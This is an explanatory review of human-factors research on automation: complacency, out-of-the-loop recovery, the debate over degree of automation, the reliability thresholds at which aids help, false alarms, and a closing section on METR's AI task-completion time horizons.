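In *Flying the Needles* (2016), Andreas Haslbeck and Hans-Jürgen Hoermann found that recent practice predicted how accurately airline pilots flew by hand better than total flying experience did. They had 126 randomly selected pilots fly a manual approach using an instrument landing system, which sends out radio beams that mark the correct path to the runway. The pilots had only raw instrument readings to guide them. Long-haul pilots strayed further from the path than short-haul pilots.

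The two studies seem to disagree about whether manual skill fades, but they measured it differently. Casner's team graded overall performance, so a pilot could be slightly off course and still do well, while Haslbeck and Hoermann measured small deviations in a large group. Pilots could lose some precision and still fly safely by hand.

Neither study shows exactly how much of the loss is due to automation. Long-haul pilots make fewer flights each month, so they would get less practice at landing even in an aircraft with no autopilot. Researchers can't randomly assign pilots to ten years on long-haul routes, and a simulator session of a few hours is too short for a skill to fade. So the evidence on skill is realistic, but it shows cause and effect less clearly than the laboratory evidence on complacency does.

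The difference Casner's team found between manual and mental skills matters for other kinds of work. Practising landings maintains a pilot's handling of the aircraft, but not necessarily the ability to work out what is happening without a computer. That ability is most of the skill in jobs such as medicine and programming.

### The out-of-the-loop problem

Together these effects produce the out-of-the-loop problem, a person's reduced ability to notice a failure and take over after the machine has been doing the work. For example, the line that delivers the sedative may become blocked while an anaesthetist is supervising AsisTIVA, the automated system described earlier. The anaesthetist first has to notice that something is wrong, and complacency delays this. They then need situation awareness to work out that the fault is in the line, not in the monitor or the patient, and skill to restore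 the right dose by hand. Workload affects every step, because a sudden failure can turn a quiet job into a very busy one within seconds.

The delays add up, so a small effect on each step can matter if the patient has only a minute or two. They also make each other worse. An anaesthetist who doesn't check the machine will have an out-of-date picture of the patient, and one who is out of practice will need more attention for dosing, which leaves less for finding the cause. Researchers measure the combined result as return-to-manual performance, which is how well a person does the task once the automation stops. It directly measures what a designer wants to know, but it doesn't show which steps went wrong.

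In a study at Idaho National Laboratory, *Enabling Situation Awareness Under High Levels of Automation*, Le Blanc, Spielman and colleagues (2015) used a simplified simulation of a chemical plant to compare four ways of dividing work between operators and the machine. In the manual condition, operators did everything. In the intermediate condition, the machine suggested actions and carried out whatever the operator chose. In the adaptable condition, operators could hand over any of four tasks to the machine and take them back. In the automatic condition, operators only monitored the machine and took control if necessary. The main measure of performance was how long the process spent outside its permitted range.

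More automation improved performance in normal conditions but led to poorer awareness and poorer performance after a fault, when fully automatic operation did worse than manual control. Researchers have since pooled the results of other studies that looked for the same pattern.

Le Blanc and colleagues had hoped the adaptable arrangement would avoid this, because operators who choose what to delegate might stay involved. In normal conditions, it came closer to the performance of full automation than the intermediate arrangement did, but it was no better for awareness or handling faults.

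More reliable machines may not solve the problem either. *Situation awareness and the future of automation*, a presentation of Endsley's work, describes what she calls the automation conundrum: the more automation a system has, and the more reliable it is, the less likely its operators are to know what they need to know and be able to take over. People who work with an unreliable machine at least stay in practice. The conundrum is a generalisation, not a law, and the 1993 experiments fit it only partly, because people in them also did badly at monitoring a machine that was consistently unreliable.

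### Why the effects can conflict

When a task is automated, workload, awareness, monitoring and skill often don't get better or worse together. Reducing workload can improve awareness by giving people time to think about the whole situation, but it can also reduce awareness if the work taken away kept them informed. Maintaining skill conflicts more directly with reducing workload, because people have to do a task to practise it. For example, an airline that asks its pilots to fly more approaches by hand protects their skill but adds to their workload.

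The results also depend on which stage a designer automates. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), Endsley and Kaber had 30 people do a simulated control task, with the work divided between person and computer in various ways. Workload was lower and awareness was higher when the computer chose between options. Performance in normal operation improved most when the computer carried out the actions, but people then recovered less well when the automation failed.

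That result is very different from that of the air traffic control study, where more automation meant higher workload and lower awareness. Both can be right, because a computer that chooses an option may leave a person free to watch the process, while the controllers' tool gave them something more to look at and drew their eyes away from the radar. A designer has to find out whether a particular machine frees or takes up attention, and what people will do with any it frees, rather than assume that automation always reduces awareness.

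### The dispute over the concepts

Some researchers doubt that concepts such as complacency and situation awareness explain anything. In *Human factors and folk models* (2004), Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel argued that these concepts are folk models, everyday ideas with scientific-sounding names. In their view, the concepts replace one label with another instead of breaking behaviour down into more basic processes, are too vague to prove wrong, and lead people to apply them too readily to new situations.

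Blaming complacency for the Eastern Airlines crash near Miami is circular if the only evidence of complacency is that the crew failed to notice the autopilot disengaging. Saying that the crew lost situation awareness is also circular if it only means that they didn't know what was going on.

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens replied in 2008 with *Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Trust in Automation*. They argued that many experiments support these concepts, and that researchers can measure them through behaviour, physiology and people's own ratings. They also stressed that the concepts are distinct from performance. Two pilots may fly equally well while one is close to the limit of what they can handle, and measuring workload can reveal the difference before either makes a mistake. A person can also understand a situation perfectly and still respond badly.

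Workload and situation awareness are testable concepts. Researchers can measure workload with a secondary task and awareness with SAGAT questions. Neither score depends on whether the person later handles a failure well, so researchers can check whether it predicts the outcome. Predictions about these concepts can also be wrong. Le Blanc and colleagues expected adaptable automation to improve awareness, but their measurements showed that it didn't.

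The criticism is more serious for complacency. In the 1993 experiments, missed failures were the evidence of complacency, so complacency can't also explain them. The experiments still showed that people miss more failures when the machine behaves consistently and other tasks compete for their attention, and a designer can use that finding without settling what complacency is. Recording what people check, as Bahner, Hüper and Manzey did, removes the circularity.

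Accident investigators rarely have a record of how often the crew looked at their instruments. Without independent evidence of that, and of how often the crew should have looked, blaming complacency adds little to saying that they missed something.

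## Does more automation make failures harder to recover from?

In the simulated chemical plant at Idaho National Laboratory, more automation helped operators in normal conditions but left them worse off after a fault. This pattern is called the routine–failure trade-off, the claim that more automation improves results when it works and worsens them when it fails. It is also called the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree falls harder.

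According to the trade-off, the more of a job a machine had been doing, the more people struggle when it fails. Because people would be expected to struggle after any failure of a machine they rely on, researchers have to test this by comparing at least two degrees of automation (the ranking that combines stage and level). They also have to measure performance both while the automation works and after it fails. The claim would be false if people recovered equally well at every degree, provided the study had enough participants to detect a difference. It would be partly false if recovery got worse only above a certain degree, because designers could then automate up to that point without making recovery harder.

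Automation can fail by stopping or by giving wrong advice. When it stops, people know they have to take over, and recovery depends on whether they can still do the work. When its advice is wrong, they first have to notice the error. The experiments on these two kinds of failure don't entirely agree.

### Wrong facts and wrong recommendations

In 1990, Crocoll and Coury ran one of the earliest relevant experiments. Participants in a simulated air-defence task identified aircraft and decided whether to engage them. An automated aid identified each aircraft for one group, only recommended whether to engage for another, and did both for a third. All three groups benefited about equally when the aid was always right. When it was sometimes wrong, wrong recommendations did much more harm than wrong identifications.

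One possible reason is that people who are told an aircraft is hostile still have to decide whether to fire, which gives them a chance to check other evidence, while people who are told to fire can skip that step. Identifying an aircraft is information analysis and recommending an attack is decision selection, so the result suggests that a machine's mistakes do more damage when it automates the later stage.

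Two later experiments had similar results. In 2001, Nadine Sarter and Beth Schroeder gave pilots an aid for dealing with ice in flight. One version reported whether the ice was on the wings or the tail, and another also recommended what to do. Both versions helped when they were right, but pilots did worse than with no aid when the aid was wrong, especially if it made recommendations. Pilots followed the recommendations even when the feel of the aircraft contradicted them. In 2007, Ericka Rovira and colleagues studied military command decisions and found that accuracy fell most when an aid that named a single best option was wrong.

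### A life-support system with three aids

In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) tested both kinds of failure in one experiment. They trained 56 engineering students to supervise the simulated life-support system of a space capsule. When a part such as a valve or a sensor failed, the student had to find the cause, order the right repair and control the affected system by hand during the one-minute repair. Meanwhile, the student had to record the carbon dioxide level every minute and click on an icon whenever it appeared.

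The researchers randomly divided the students into four groups of 14. One group had no aid. The others had an aid that did one of the following:

- It diagnosed the fault.
- It diagnosed the fault and listed what to do.
- It diagnosed the fault, listed what to do and did it once the student agreed.

The experiment had five blocks of 40 minutes, each with six faults. Everyone worked by hand in the first block. The aided groups used their aids in the next three blocks and worked by hand again in the last. At the end of the fourth block, the aid misdiagnosed an extra fault, its only mistake in the experiment. The researchers had warned the students that the aid was not perfect and told them to check its diagnoses.

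While the aids worked, the aided groups went from 81–86% correct diagnoses to almost 100%, and the group without an aid reached 91%. The most automated aid helped most. Students who had it dealt with a fault in about 21 seconds, compared with 28 for the other two aids, and the oxygen level was out of range for about 103 seconds, compared with roughly 140. Their workload also fell the most. Part of this advantage arose because only that aid controlled the oxygen for them.

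When the aids were taken away, the two groups who had made the repairs themselves kept the oxygen in range much better than they had in the first block, probably because of practice. The group whose aid had made the repairs for them did slightly worse than before. Manzey and colleagues call this evidence weak, and it comes from comparing the two less automated groups, combined, with the third. All three aids had also done the diagnosing, but no group became slower or less accurate at diagnosis.

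The result was different when the aid's diagnosis was wrong. Of the 42 students with an aid, 18 accepted the wrong diagnosis, while 13 of the 14 students without an aid identified the same fault correctly. But the degree of automation made no detectable difference. Six students accepted the wrong diagnosis from the aid that only diagnosed, seven from the aid that also listed actions and five from the aid that carried them out. Groups of 14 are too small to rule out a moderate difference, but there is no sign here of the pattern that Crocoll and Coury found.

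Of the 18 students who accepted the wrong diagnosis, 11 had opened all the readings needed to show that it was wrong. They spent no longer on each reading than they had when the aid was right, whereas students who caught the mistake slowed down. People can apparently look at contradictory evidence without taking it in, so a record of what they opened does not prove that they checked it properly.

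### Eighteen experiments together

In 2014, Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens, Huiyang Li and Dietrich Manzey published a meta-analysis of 18 experiments, each of which compared at least two degrees of automation. Few of the experiments reported effect sizes, so Onnasch and colleagues used ranks, because the usual method of averaging effect sizes would have excluded most of the experiments.

They ranked the conditions in each experiment by degree of automation, with manual work lowest. Then they ranked the same conditions by result, and counted two conditions as tied if they did not differ significantly. Kendall's tau, a rank correlation, measures how well the two rankings agree, from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse. With no ties in degree of automation, the formula is:

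τ = (C − D) / √(P × U)

P is the number of pairs of conditions, and U is the number of those pairs that are not tied on the result. C is the number of pairs in which the more automated condition scored higher, and D is the number in which it scored lower.

In the life-support experiment, for example, the four conditions make six pairs. In routine work, the more automated condition did better in five pairs, and the two less automated aids tied in the sixth, so τ is 5 / √(6 × 5), or 0.91. For the return to manual work, there were only three groups to compare, which makes three pairs. The group with the most automated aid did worse than the other two, which tied, so τ is −2 / √(3 × 2), or −0.82.

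Onnasch and colleagues averaged these figures across experiments:

| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation | Positive | Zero or nearly zero | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine performance, main task | 16 | .51 | 12 | 3 | 1 |
| Return-to-manual performance, main task | 9 | −.34 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Routine performance, secondary task | 8 | .29 | 3 | 5 | 0 |
| Return-to-manual performance, secondary task | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
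| Subjective workload | 12 | −.24 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −.29 | 2 | 4 | 5 |

More automation clearly helps in routine work, but it is less certain that it harms performance after a breakdown, since that effect appeared in five of nine experiments. Onnasch and colleagues used one-sided tests, which look for an effect only in the predicted direction. That is defensible for a prediction made in advance, but the result for return-to-manual performance (p = .03) would not be significant at the usual .05 level on a two-sided test. The fall in workload was not statistically significant even on a one-sided test.

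Ranks also leave out the size of an effect. The −0.82 from the life-support experiment is large, but it rests on the small change that its authors called weak. Conversely, a real difference counts as a tie if a small experiment fails to detect it. A designer therefore can't use an average of −.34 to estimate how many seconds or mistakes a higher degree of automation will add.

The figure for situation awareness needs particular care because Onnasch and colleagues combined direct measures, such as questions asked during a pause, with indirect signs, such as following wrong advice. The life-support experiment also contributes −0.71, the value the formula gives if all three aids tie and the group without an aid does better than each of them. That is evidence that having an aid matters, but not that the degree of automation does.

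Endsley and Kiris suggested that an intermediate degree of automation might offer most of the benefit while keeping people able to take over. Onnasch and colleagues found no safe intermediate degree. To them, each increase in automation seems to add some risk, so "medium is best" is too simple a rule.

### The line between analysis and decision

Onnasch and colleagues' most influential finding is that the risk rises sharply when automation goes from analysing information to selecting an action. In the six experiments that compared systems on either side of this boundary, the average correlation was .68 with routine performance and −.90 with return-to-manual performance. They explain this with the generation effect, a finding from memory research that people remember what they produce themselves better than what they are given. Operators who choose their own actions should therefore keep a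 better grasp of the situation. If recovery is a serious concern, Onnasch and colleagues recommend keeping people at least partly involved in choosing and carrying out actions.

However, the −.90 comes from only two experiments: the life-support experiment (−.82) and a 2011 experiment by Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (−1). The same three researchers ran both, and two of them also worked on the meta-analysis. The other four experiments, including those by Crocoll and Coury, Sarter and Schroeder, and Rovira and colleagues, have no figure for return-to-manual performance. The results may still be right, but two experiments by one team are weak evidence for a general boundary.

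In the life-support experiment, recovery also declined at a higher level of automation than the supposed boundary between diagnosing and recommending actions. Students whose aid recommended actions recovered as well as those whose aid only diagnosed. Only students whose aid carried out the actions did worse. A single correlation across all three groups does not show where the drop occurred.

The experiments on wrong advice are better evidence for the boundary, since three of them found that wrong recommendations do more harm than wrong information. The −.90 concerns complete breakdowns, so it does not include their results on wrong advice. A designer can reasonably worry more about an aid that recommends than about one that informs, mainly because people may follow a bad recommendation. There is much less evidence that they will be unable to work without the aid.

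More automation can even help recovery. In 2002, Bernd Lorenz and colleagues used an earlier version of the life-support task to compare an aid that recommended actions with one that took them unless the person objected. People with the second aid did better after a breakdown, apparently because they spent more time checking its diagnoses. Manzey and colleagues warn that the two groups worked under different time pressure and that practice had a strong effect, so the cause is unclear. Still, the result suggests that recovery depends on what people do while the machine is working, which the degree of automation only partly determines.

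### Professional crews in a nuclear control room

Most participants in the 18 experiments were students doing tasks they had just learned. *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) examined whether the trade-off also holds for professionals. Eight licensed crews of three worked in a full simulator of a nuclear power plant, following procedures with the help of a computer system. Each crew worked with four degrees of automation, starting with manual procedures.

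Each scenario began with a routine test of the plant's pressure relief valves. One valve stuck open, and the crew was supposed to isolate it by closing another valve. A disturbance and then an automatic reactor shutdown brought the relief system back into use, so the stuck valve caused trouble again. The automated procedure could not continue because the conditions for its next step had not been met.

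According to the trade-off, crews with more automation should have handled the stuck valve worse and known less about the state of the plant. Jamieson and Skraaning found no effect of automation on how crews handled the failure or on their workload. Contrary to the prediction, situation awareness rose with more automation.

Jamieson and Skraaning's *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* appears to present the same experiment and adds three related studies. In one, automated procedures made routine work more efficient without affecting how people handled failures. But most participants were engineers, not licensed operators, and they worked alone and did not have to use the system. In a 2009 study, automation took a simulated plant from a cold start to half power, and operators stepped in when something failed. Experts identified 17 occasions on which an operator had probably fallen out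 of the loop, but after studying these cases, Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the expected loss of performance was absent. In a 1998 study, experts had classified six realistic scenarios by level of automation. Jamieson and Skraaning could not reproduce this classification from data on what the automatic devices did, and different formulas supported almost any classification. They suggest, as a pessimistic reading, that the level of automation can't be separated from the task in real work.

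Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, who defend the trade-off, replied the same year in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, raising five objections to the experiment with licensed crews.

The most fundamental objection is that the valve broke, not the computer system that guided the crew through the procedure. A working aid might well help a crew deal with a broken valve, and a more automated one might help more. Wickens and colleagues argue that to test the trade-off, researchers would have to switch off the aid or make it give wrong instructions. The objection is strong if failure means only an error or breakdown in the aid. It is weaker from the crew's point of view, because the automated procedure had stopped and they had to sort out the problem themselves.

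Another objection is to the measure of awareness. After each scenario, operators rated how important eight plant measurements had been, and the researchers compared their ratings with those of experts. An operator may know that a valve's position is important without knowing whether it is open. Jamieson and Skraaning defended the measure by arguing that the stuck valve mattered throughout the scenario and that pausing a realistic simulation disrupts the work. Their argument doesn't show that the operators knew the state of the plant at the critical moment, so the finding that awareness rose is weak evidence against the trade-off. This objection doesn't apply to the separate finding of no effect on performance.

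Wickens and colleagues also thought that the operators' own reports deserved more weight in the experiment. Operators reported more trouble staying in the loop with more automation, a statistically clear effect. Jamieson and Skraaning answered that such ratings may reflect unfamiliarity with the system or dislike of automation. That is possible, but experienced operators may also notice that they are near their limit before their performance suffers, so designers have good reason to take the complaint seriously.

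With only eight crews, the experiment could also have missed a real effect, so Jamieson and Skraaning added data from two more scenarios. They still found no effect on response time or task performance (p = .78 and .70). They estimated that this analysis had a 94% chance of detecting an effect of the size they assumed (its statistical power). The reanalysis makes a large effect unlikely, but a smaller one could still matter in a nuclear plant.

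The last objection is that the experiment did not measure routine performance, so it could not compare the benefits of automation with its drawbacks. That is true, but few people dispute that automation improves routine work. The disputed claim is that more automation makes failures harder to recover from, and the experiment did test that, at least for failures in the plant.

Jamieson and Skraaning stood by their sceptical conclusion in their reply, *The Harder They Fall* (2020). They had already asked, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, why design guidance still relied on a model whose predictions they doubted.

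Other studies in realistic settings do little to settle the question, because most were small. In a 2005 experiment by Ulla Metzger and Parasuraman, 20 air traffic controllers used an aid that detected conflicts between aircraft. They did better with the aid than by hand when it worked. When it failed, they tended to do worse than by hand, but the difference was not significant (p = .14). The meta-analysis recorded this as no effect and Endsley cites it as support for the trade-off, but the result is consistent with either interpretation.

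### What would count against the trade-off?

Endsley returned to the dispute in 2024, accepting that a stuck valve is typical of the failures operators face but agreeing with the other four objections. She added that crews who met a stuck valve in every scenario would soon have expected one. Jamieson and Skraaning replied that the crews varied widely in whether and when they found the solution, which would be surprising if they had learned the answer.

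The two sides also disagree about what the trade-off predicts. Endsley argues that more automation makes people more likely to fall out of the loop, but that training, a clear display or the absence of competing tasks can prevent this, so a few experiments without the effect do not refute the trade-off. Skraaning and Jamieson read the model as a general prediction about more automation, and think its supporters have to demonstrate it in realistic work or change it.

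Endsley is right that a tendency can have exceptions. But if supporters can explain every failed prediction afterwards by pointing to a good display or an undemanding task, designers can no longer use the claim to predict what will happen. For it to be useful, supporters have to specify in advance where the effect should appear. The psychologist Shayne Loft suggested that researchers also use Bayesian statistics, which, unlike an ordinary significance test, can measure how strongly the data favour "no effect" over an effect.

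Endsley also drew on 26 aviation accidents and incidents that Gawron had collected, and counted problems of awareness or being out of the loop in 58% of them. These cases show that experienced professionals have this problem, but they can't show that it becomes more common as automation increases, because a list of accidents leaves out the flights on which a crew with highly automated equipment recovered without trouble.

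### What counts as an automation failure?

The argument over the stuck valve led Skraaning and Jamieson to propose a classification of automation failures, which drew fifteen commentaries in 2024. They distinguished three kinds:

- An elementary failure is a fault in the automation itself, such as a loss of power or a programming error.
- A systemic failure arises from how the automation is connected to everything else, for example when a faulty sensor feeds it false data.
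- A breakdown in human–automation interaction happens when the design doesn't suit the people using it, for example because the machine changes mode without making this clear.

They listed mistakes by people and organisations separately, such as switching a system off by accident or training operators poorly.

The 2009 crash of Turkish Airlines Flight 1951 near Amsterdam shows why systemic failures matter. A faulty altimeter indicated that the aircraft was almost on the ground, so the automatic throttle reduced power as if for landing. Because the throttle was working as designed and had not switched itself off, the pilots had to realise that it was acting on a false reading.

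Laboratory studies rarely include failures like this. Kanaan and Donmez reviewed driving studies for one of the commentaries and found only two that used a systemic failure. Loft criticized experiments, including his own, for usually making automation fail at random and several times in a session. Professionals often know the circumstances in which a system is unreliable and can prepare for them. But people who have just seen a machine fail are more likely to notice its next failure, so repeated failures in a session may make people look better at catching them than they would be at work.

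The classification makes the earlier results easier to interpret. The −.34 in the meta-analysis comes from cases in which the automation broke down completely and people had to do the task by hand. Applying that figure to a faulty sensor or a confusing mode assumes that people recover in the same way, which the meta-analysis did not test. The classification neither confirms nor refutes the trade-off, however, and as Endsley objected, nobody has yet shown that people respond differently to each kind of failure.

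*Levels of Automation for a Computer-Based Procedure for Simulated Nuclear Power Plant* (Schreck, Matthews and colleagues, 2025) examines how the level of automation affects workload and trust. *A Level-of-Automation Testbed for Nuclear Power Plants* (2025) notes that advanced reactors are close to deployment and that there are economic reasons to automate them more heavily.

To meet both sides' objections, researchers would have to test professional crews in realistic scenarios. They would measure routine performance, then make the aid fail without warning, sometimes by stopping and sometimes by acting on false data, and record what the crews knew about the plant at that moment. Each crew can be surprised only once, so the researchers would need many crews, and licensed operators and full-scale simulators are expensive and hard to book.

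## How reliable must automation be before it helps?

The trade-off between routine performance and performance during failures matters only for automation that usually works. An aid that is often wrong offers little benefit even in routine work, and people who must check all its output may end up with more to do than before. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens acknowledged in 2000 that unreliable automation is unlikely to reduce workload or improve awareness.

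Reliability can still come second in the procedure, because a reliability figure describes only the machine. A machine that is right in 90% of cases may be very useful if the person has the time and the evidence to catch nearly all of its errors, but it may be dangerous if the design hides the evidence or the person has stopped looking. A designer can't decide whether 90% is enough without knowing what people do about the errors.

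### What a failure rate leaves out

The 2000 paper warns designers to be sceptical of precise-looking reliability figures, such as .997, because they estimate a mean and the variation around it can be large.

Two machines can both fail in 1% of cases on average but differ in when they fail. One might fail at the same rate every day, while the other works perfectly on 19 days out of 20 and fails in 20% of cases on the remaining day, perhaps because of bad weather. Control room staff who planned for one failure in 100 cases could cope with the first machine. The second would overwhelm them on the bad day, after they had spent 19 days getting out of the habit of checking.

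The paper also warns that automation can fail even when nothing is broken, because the designer's assumptions don't hold in a particular situation. Counting past breakdowns gives a useful probability only if future conditions resemble past ones, and nobody can say how often an unforeseen situation will arise. Testing helps, but large programs can interact with the systems around them in more ways than engineers can test.

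### The evidence for a 70% threshold

Researchers who want a minimum reliability figure usually cite *The benefits of imperfect diagnostic automation* (2007), in which Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon pooled experiments on aids that detect or diagnose something. In *Separation Management* (2012), a technical note for the US Federal Aviation Administration, Rein, Masalonis and colleagues describe the method and try to improve it.

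Wickens and Dixon included experiments that compared an imperfect aid with no aid and reported how often the aid was right. Participants also had to know that the aid made mistakes and be able to see all the raw data it used. By Rein and colleagues' count, 16 studies qualified, with 35 comparisons between them. A comparison usually scored 1 if people did significantly better with the aid, −1 if they did significantly worse, and 0 if there was no significant difference. Wickens and Dixon fitted a straight line relating these scores to reliability. The line crossed zero at 70% reliability (95% confidence interval 63% to 77%), below which an aid was more likely to do harm than good.

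Like the ranks in the meta-analysis of 18 experiments, these scores leave out the size of an effect. Rein and colleagues used Cohen's d instead, which is the difference between average performance with and without the aid, divided by the standard deviation. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.8 a large one. They dropped several of the original studies, mostly because these didn't compare a specific aid with having no aid, and added three others. Their 34 comparisons from 12 studies gave this line:

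d = 7.11 × reliability − 4.64

It crosses zero at 65%, which is close to the original figure. But the confidence interval for the crossing point runs from 39% to 72%, and reliability accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in the results.

The threshold also depends on very few studies. Only two of the 12 found that people did worse with an aid, and the same research group ran both, using similar tasks. Rein and colleagues point out that without those two there would be no crossing point to estimate. So 70% is a reasonable warning that an aid wrong a third of the time may do harm, but there is too little evidence to make it a standard.

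### Why the threshold varies

These are some of the results that Rein and colleagues collected:

| Aided task | Other tasks at the same time? | Reliability of the aid | Effect on performance (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial visual search | No | 67% | 2.89 and 3.23 |
| Driving a car | No | 71% | 1.07 |
| Air traffic control | Yes | 75% | 0.49 |
| Operating an unmanned aircraft | Yes | 64% | −0.78 to −0.42 |
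| Operating an unmanned aircraft | Yes | 80% | −0.33 and −0.02 |

An aid that was right 67% of the time helped people a great deal in a visual search. Another aid, which was right 80% of the time, did not help people operating an unmanned aircraft and may have made them slightly worse. The line predicts an improvement of about 1.05 for the second aid. People with nothing else to do can check each of the aid's judgements, which may explain part of the difference, though the experiments also differed in many other ways.

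Whether an aid helps also depends on the person's own ability. An aid that is right 80% of the time could help a trainee who would be right 60% of the time alone, but mislead an expert who would be right 95% of the time. The expert could ignore the aid, but Wickens and Colcombe (2007) note in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* that people may keep depending on an aid whose reliability has dropped below about 75%, even when they would do better without it.

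Measured reliability depends on which cases the tester counts. Rein and colleagues wanted to know whether a program that warns air traffic controllers of conflicts between aircraft was accurate enough to put on the radar controller's screen. Engineers had tested it on pairs of aircraft that came within 25 nautical miles and 4,000 feet of each other. Many of these pairs were never close to a conflict, and the program correctly gave no warning. Its reliability was above the confidence interval for the threshold when all of these correct non-warnings were counted, and below the interval when none were. Rein and colleagues concluded that a correct non-warning should count only if it is informative to the controller, and that working controllers would have to help decide which ones are.

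### Misses and false alarms

An alarm can miss a hazard or sound when there is none, and a single reliability percentage combines these errors even though they affect people differently. Joachim Meyer distinguished compliance (acting on an alarm when it sounds) from reliance (assuming all is well when it doesn't). False alarms give people a reason to comply less, while misses give them a reason to rely less and keep watching the raw data, which leaves them less attention for other work.

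Schuler (2024), in *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, pooled earlier experiments and found that people more often followed alarms without checking when a larger share of the alarms were true, and more often accepted silence without checking when a larger share of the silences were correct. In Schuler's own experiments, people who tracked a moving target while looking for threats in images adjusted separately to false alarms and misses. They also accepted some mistakes about threats to give the tracking more attention, which is sensible if both tasks count.

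Researchers disagree about whether false alarms or misses do more damage. In 2007, Dixon, Wickens and Jason McCarley compared two aids that were each right 60% of the time. One caught every hazard but gave a false alarm in 80% of the cases without a hazard. The other never gave a false alarm but caught only 20% of hazards. In Rein and colleagues' calculations, the aid with false alarms reduced performance by more than two standard deviations on both measures. The aid with misses reduced it by about one standard deviation on one measure and not at all on the other. Dixon and colleagues concluded that false alarms reduced both compliance and reliance, perhaps because people who stop trusting the alarm when it sounds also stop trusting it when it is silent.

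Wickens and Colcombe, by contrast, found that an alerting system prone to misses was harmful, while one that gave four false alarms for every miss could still help. Their results are compatible with the finding above if people tolerate some false alarms but not an alarm that sounds in most safe cases. A designer usually has to accept more of one error to get less of the other, and the right balance depends on how much harm each error does.

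### Why most alarms can be false

How many alarms are true depends on how common the hazard is as well as on the quality of the detector. If h is the proportion of cases with a hazard, s is the detection rate and f is the false alarm rate, then:

share of alarms that are true = s × h / (s × h + f × (1 − h))

Suppose a detector catches 95% of hazards and gives a false alarm in 5% of safe cases. Here is what happens in 100,000 cases:

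| | Hazard in 1 case in 1,000 | Hazard in 1 case in 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Hazards | 100 | 10,000 |
| True alarms | 95 | 9,500 |
| False alarms | 4,995 | 4,500 |
| Share of alarms that are true | about 2% | about 68% |
| Missed hazards | 5 | 500 |
| Share of silences that are correct | 99.995% | 99.4% |

The detector is right 95% of the time in both columns, but when the hazard is rare, staff who respond to every alarm will find nothing about 98 times out of 100. To make half the alarms true without missing more hazards, engineers would have to cut the false alarm rate from 5% to about 0.1%.

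Overall accuracy is also a poor guide when hazards are rare. A device that never sounds would be right in 99.9% of the cases in the first column, more often than the detector, but it would be useless.

An aid can help even when most of its alerts are false. In one of the visual search experiments in Rein and colleagues' collection, only 23% of the aid's alerts were true, yet people did much better with it than without it. They had no other task, so looking at a false alert did little harm. Interrupting an anaesthetist during an operation would do more harm.

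### Why people check a reliable machine less

Reliability also affects the human performance that the primary criteria measure. In Schuler's pooled results, people checked the aid's output less often when the aid was more accurate, which fits Endsley's automation conundrum.

When a machine improves, people may check it less, and this can cancel out the improvement. Suppose a machine fails 100 times in 10,000 cases and people catch 95 of the failures, so five get through. A better machine fails only ten times, but people have grown used to it and catch only three, so seven get through, two more than before.

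The argument is weaker for large gains in reliability, which will usually reduce the number of uncaught failures even if people become much less watchful. A small gain may not. If failures fall from 100 to ten, at most ten can go uncaught. That could be more than before only if people were catching over 90% of the old machine's failures. In the 1993 experiments on complacency, even the best group caught only roughly four-fifths when they had other tasks to do.

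### Highlighting and filtering

Whether people can catch an error depends on what the machine shows them. The 2000 paper distinguishes highlighting, which draws attention to some items and leaves the rest visible, from filtering, which shows only the items the machine selects.

Suppose a program sorts 1,000 documents for a judge. Twenty are relevant, and the program finds 19 of them. If it highlights those 19 and leaves the rest visible, the judge may still find the twentieth. If it filters out the rest, the judge can't find the twentieth, however careful or experienced they are. The program is equally reliable in both designs, but with filtering, its reliability limits how well the judge can do.

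Highlighting some items doesn't guarantee that anyone looks at the others. The students in Skitka's experiment had accurate instruments and still missed many events that their aid failed to flag. Highlighting also saves less work than filtering, because a judge who reads all 1,000 documents gains very little from the program. A compromise is to filter but let people open the hidden items, and to have someone regularly inspect a random sample of them. The sample lets users estimate how much the filter misses, which they could not otherwise know.

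Wickens and Dixon included only experiments in which people could see the raw data, so their 70% threshold doesn't apply to filtering. A filter would need to be much more reliable than an aid that highlights, unless the data it hides doesn't matter.

### What one success rate leaves out for AI models

Developers often describe an AI model's ability by the share of test tasks it completes. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, also relates success to task length. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that the model is predicted to complete with a given probability. METR publishes horizons for 50% and 80% success on software tasks.

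According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, each model attempts each task about eight times, and METR fits a curve that predicts success from the logarithm of the time a human takes. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, put Claude Opus 4.5's 50% horizon at 320 minutes. A correction in March lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%. By May, METR could say only that a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, had a horizon of at least 16 hours, because METR's tasks were too short to measure longer horizons reliably.

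These figures are impressive, but a 50% horizon is the task length at which the model fails half the time. The horizon shrinks quickly as the required success rate rises. Suppose doubling the length of a task halves the odds of success, and a model has an even chance on five-hour tasks. An 80% chance means odds of four to one, so the task has to be a quarter as long, or 75 minutes. A 99% chance means odds of 99 to one, which leaves tasks of about three minutes. If the odds fell more slowly with task length, these horizons would be even further apart. Even the 80% horizon allows one failure in five, far more than most organisations would accept from a machine that works unsupervised.

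The curve is also uncertain. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks barely get harder for AI as the time a human needs rises from 2 to 30 minutes, but get steadily harder after that. Going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier than going from 30-minute tasks to five-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases. Another reanalysis, ErnestScribbler's (2026) *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that the rate at which horizons double hardly changed under different assumptions, but that a plausible systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times longer or shorter.

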